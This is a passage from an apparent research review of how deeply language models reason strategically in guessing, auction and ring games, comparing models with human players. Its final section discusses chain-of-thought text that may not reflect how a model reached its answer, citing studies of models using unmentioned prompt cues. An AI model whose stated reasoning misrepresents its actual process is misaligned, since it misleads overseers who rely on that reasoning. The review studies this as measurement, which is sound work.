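| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.51 | 0.68 to 2.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 to 1.43 |
| Humans | 0.00 | 1.78 | 0.81 to 3.00 |

All four models have a lower τ in the less famous games. The drop is largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could work out a single best reply but mostly gave level-0 and level-1 guesses. This drop is consistent with the model partly recalling its answers in the p-beauty contest, but harder arithmetic could also explain it, because a level-2 guess requires working out two best replies in a row and attending to the limits.

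The human estimate rises from 0.00 to 1.78, which supports the earlier suspicion that the zero came from the fitting method. Of the three reasoning models, only o1-preview came close to three steps, and the other two were about level with people, although Zhang and Sarkar summarise the results as reasoning models reaching about three steps and humans fewer than two.

Each set of 16 answers can stand in for one human subject, so researchers can check whether a language model follows the same rule throughout. Kader and Lee fit a statistical model with random errors to each set and average the results. Counting exact matches would make better use of the design, because an average of 1.94 could come from a language model that always reasons two steps or from one that alternates between one step and three.

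Reasoning depth also varies between types of game. In the 11–20 game, Kader and Lee found the deepest reasoning in Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, while o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 made many level-0 or seemingly random requests. Even if some of those requests were equilibrium choices, a τ estimated from one game poorly predicts a model's τ in another.

### Changing a distant player's payoffs

All of these tests assume a starting point for the levels. The ring games that Jin used avoid this assumption. Terri Kneeland introduced these games in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015).

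In a simplified version, four players each choose A or B in two games that differ only in Player 4's payoffs. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 15 if they and the next player both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Player 4 earns more from A in one game and more from B in the other, whatever the other players choose.

Player 4 should switch from A to B. Player 3 should also switch, but only if she believes that player 4 responds to money. Player 2 should switch only if he believes that player 3 holds that belief, and player 1 needs one more layer of reasoning. If the same person plays every position in both games, the positions in which she switches show how many layers she uses. Someone choosing at random would switch from A to B in all four positions about once in 256 attempts.

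The method assumes that a player who doesn't reason as far as player 4 ignores player 4's payoffs, and so makes the same choice in both games. She can have any anchor and any belief about the next player, as long as both are the same in the two games. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that everyone starts from 50.

The result is the number of layers of belief in other people's rationality, which is not quite the same as a level. Zhang and Sarkar add that Kneeland's games and their successors test only the depths that people reach, at most about four. The games also do not separate a player's ability to reason from their beliefs about other players. Someone in position 2 who sticks to A may be unable to think about player 4, or may doubt that player 3 will do so. Jin's sequential versions of the ring games address this problem of separating ability from belief in human players.

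Kneeland's assumption is less safe for language models, which may change their answers when only irrelevant details change, so a researcher would need to check for this. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) describes a two-player version for GPT models in which the opponent always earns more from option Y. The experimenters swapped the payoffs of the model's own two options to catch a preference for one label. But they kept the opponent's payoffs fixed, so a model that always answered as if the opponent would choose Y, whatever the opponent's payoffs, would also pass.

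### Whether the player uses levels at all

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both assume that players think others reason less deeply than they do. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2022) tests this assumption with a pair of games. In the first, the opponent has an option that is best whatever the player does, so a player who thinks the opponent is rational can easily predict the choice. In the second, a player who reasons in levels can also predict the opponent's choice, and should expect a higher payoff than in the first.

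In a study by Halevy and colleagues, people chose an action in each game and then stated how much each game was worth to them. Someone who thinks the opponent is rational but cannot predict the opponent's choice in one of two games may prefer the other. About half of the choices were inconsistent with reasoning in levels, and the share was 64% among people who believed their opponent was rational. The study used two control games to rule out other reasons for the preference. It also allowed for many possible starting points for the reasoning, so an unusual one is unlikely to explain the result.

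This is the only method here that directly tests whether a player uses levels. It doesn't show what the other half of the players were doing, and the proportion may differ in a guessing game.

### Asking what the player expects

*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) shows how a stated belief can separate players who make the same choice. In the experiment, 394 Purdue University students played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. For each game, the students picked one of ten complete plans, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they estimated what percentage of the other players would pick each plan, and earned more for accurate estimates.

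Stated beliefs can distinguish players who make the same choice for different reasons. When the payoff from cooperation was low, one student chose to always defect and expected everyone else to do the same. Gill and Rosokha class this student as level 2, because the student expected others to make the level-1 choice. A level-1 player would also always defect, but would expect all ten plans to be equally common. Another student also chose to always defect, but expected half of the others to always defect and half to punish each defection twice, a belief that fits neither level.

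People's choices and beliefs rarely match a theory exactly, so a researcher has to decide how large an error to allow. At the tolerance that assigned the most students to a single level, 15% of students fitted only level 1 in the first game, 20% fitted only level 2, 35% fitted both, and 31% fitted neither. Gill and Rosokha then divided the students who fitted both by lowering the tolerance until only one level remained. This gave 42% at level 1 and 28% at level 2, so level 1 became more common than level 2. Stated beliefs reduce the ambiguity, but much of it remains.

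The researcher can ask the model that chose 22 what average it expects. A noisy one-step player expects 50, so a forecast of 50 with a guess of 22 points to an error. A two-step player expects 33, but so might a player who knows the equilibrium, or one who takes a single step from 33. Asking what average the other players expect helps distinguish the two-step player from the one who starts from 33, because the two-step player should say 50, while the player who starts from 33 need not have an answer.

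A model that repeats 22 without making a forecast can still report one if the researcher asks afterwards, by dividing 22 by two-thirds to get 33. If the researcher asks beforehand, the model may base its guess on a forecast that it would not otherwise have made. Gill and Rosokha had their students choose a plan in the first game before telling them about the forecast. With a language model, the researcher can avoid both problems by asking for the forecast and the guess in separate conversations. The two answers then don't form a pair, but the researcher can compare their distributions.

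Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, asked four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for such forecasts. The models played a five-round contest with choices from 0 to 200 and p = 1/2. Before the first round, three models forecast an average of 100, the midpoint, and the smallest forecast 150. This is some evidence that language models start from the midpoint, although the question was about the models' actual opponents rather than unthinking players.

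If each model had guessed half the average it forecast, the first guesses would have averaged 56. The actual average was 106, so at least some models did not act on their forecasts. The smallest model often chose a number above the average it expected, which cannot be right when the target is half the average. A researcher who saw only the guess might have concluded that this model reasoned zero steps, but the forecast shows that it misunderstood the target.

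Natarajkumar and colleagues' published figures only partly support their conclusion that the larger models predicted the averages more accurately. Over the five rounds, the model with 3 billion parameters missed the true average by a mean of 14, compared with 19 for the largest model, 22 for the next largest and 31 for the smallest.

### Four games built to separate the levels

Zhang and Sarkar designed four games in which almost every reasoning level from 0 to 10 has its own action, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on them. The first is a version of the 11–20 game with requests from 50 to 70. The second is an auction in which two players bid from 0 to 10, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the third, two players claim shares of 20. If their claims total more than 20, the smaller claim earns 80% of its value and the larger earns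 nothing. The fourth has five players arranged in a ring.

The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies ranged from level 1 to 10. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other the model received 30 of the opponent's past choices. Zhang and Sarkar repeated each combination 20 times. The table shows the percentage of correct replies, first with the level described and then with past choices at the lowest of three noise settings.

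| Model | 11–20 variant | Auction | Demand game | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models usually gave the correct reply, even at depths far beyond what people typically reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one level of the correct reply at least 91% of the time, but it often stopped one level short, even though the steps it wrote were correct. This happened above level 4, where the prompts name the opponent's level directly. The model may have read "Level 5" as the level it should play, when the correct reply was level 6.

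For opponents above level 3, the prompt also explains that each level replies to the one below and describes what level 0 does. Describing the opponent's level therefore tests whether a model can follow the reasoning to a given level, not how far it would go unprompted. If a model can follow ten steps, inability to take a third step probably doesn't explain a guess of 22. The guess could still come from recall or from a belief about the other players.

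### A ring that exposes shortcuts

In three of the four games, a model can reach a deep level by extending a constant step, and Zhang and Sarkar designed the ring to catch this shortcut. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. From level 0, the choices are

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

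The choice falls by 3 at each of the first three steps. When both neighbours choose 11, choosing 8 yields 18, choosing 20 yields 20, and choosing 18 yields 21, so the level 4 choice rises to 18. A model that kept subtracting 3 would choose 8, 5 and 2 at levels 4 to 6, numbers that no level of reasoning produces.

A model that always subtracted the same amount would be correct only at levels 1 to 3, which is three of the nine levels, or 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41%, but 98% of its answers were within one level of the correct reply, which constant subtraction could not achieve. The other models scored between 71% and 87%. So most of the correct answers in the ring came from working through the steps or from a more complicated rule.

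At level 10 the ring returns to 20, the level-0 choice, so a model that answers 20 may have taken all ten steps or none. The models answered 20 in 230 of 320 trials at that depth, across both conditions. Zhang and Sarkar left these trials out of the accuracy figures because depth could not be inferred even from a correct answer.

### Inferring a level from noisy play

The scoring treats the opponent as if it always chose its level's exact action, but the choices that the models saw included random errors. The models may therefore be able to infer an opponent's level from past choices despite their low scores in the auction and the demand game, which Zhang and Sarkar interpret as a sharp loss of accuracy.

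Under the formula that generated those choices, a level-4 opponent in the auction bids 4 about 63% of the time and 5 about 23% of the time. Against this opponent, a bid of 5, which the scoring counts as correct, earns 4.0 on average, while a bid of 6 earns 4.9. A model that allowed for the opponent's errors would therefore bid one more than the "correct" amount. The results fit this well, since only 10 to 18% of the bids were exactly right but 78 to 90% were within one level.

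The gap is larger in the demand game. A level-4 opponent claims 16 less than half of the time and otherwise nearly always claims a lower number. A claim of 15, the scored answer, earns about 5.6 on average, and a claim of 12 earns about 8.9. The better claim is three levels away from the scored one, which would explain why accepting answers within one level hardly raised the scores.

This arithmetic makes the low scores weak evidence of poor inference, though it doesn't prove that the models allowed for the errors. In the 11–20 variant, the bonus is large enough that the scored answer is usually also the best reply to the noisy opponent, and the models gave that answer 81 to 91% of the time.

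Giving the player a history of past choices can help separate belief from recall as the source of a guess of 22, because a player who uses the history should change her guess when the history changes. To separate a two-step limit from a belief, the researcher also needs to score each answer against what the opponent actually does.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought can separate accounts that fit the same answer. One chain of thought might contain a prediction that the others will say 33, followed by the answer 22. Another might include the equilibrium at 0 and doubt that people will find it, then also end with 22. If the reasoning leads to 33 but the final answer is 22, that suggests an error. These distinctions hold only if the text describes how the model reached its answer.

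Zhang and Sarkar directly compared the belief about the opponent stated in each chain of thought with the final action. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the predicted opponent's choice from the text without seeing the action. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the level implied by the belief almost always matched the level of the action. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the text comes before the action and usually leads up to it. Zhang and Sarkar also excluded texts and actions that matched no single level, and they treat the measured agreement as an upper estimate.

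When the models saw past choices instead, they sometimes wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Each model was more accurate in the trials where it made such a statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40% of those trials and 19% of the others. Zhang and Sarkar suggest that better models make these statements more often, but their figures don't show this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made them in only 6% of trials but was right about 21% of the time overall, slightly more often than the other three models. The same scoring problem affects these percentages.

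Agreement between text and action does not show that the text produced the action. Zhang and Sarkar cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models often use parts of a prompt that their explanations never mention, or explain an answer they had already reached. Barez and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), and Kambhampati and colleagues, in a 2026 position paper, go further and question whether the text describes the model's computation at all. In a guessing game, a model could take 22 from an example in the rules and then write out the familiar steps from 50 to 22.

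A model's written reasoning can also contradict its conclusion. In a rock–paper–scissors test in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that its opponent was repeating paper, rock and scissors in a loop, but still concluded that the opponent followed no particular pattern.

A researcher can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose the model writes that the others will choose 33. The researcher replaces 33 with 60 and lets the model continue. If it still answers 22, the sentence probably did not determine the answer. If it answers 40, it used the sentence, although it may have learned both the sentence and the multiplication by two-thirds from a textbook explanation of the game.
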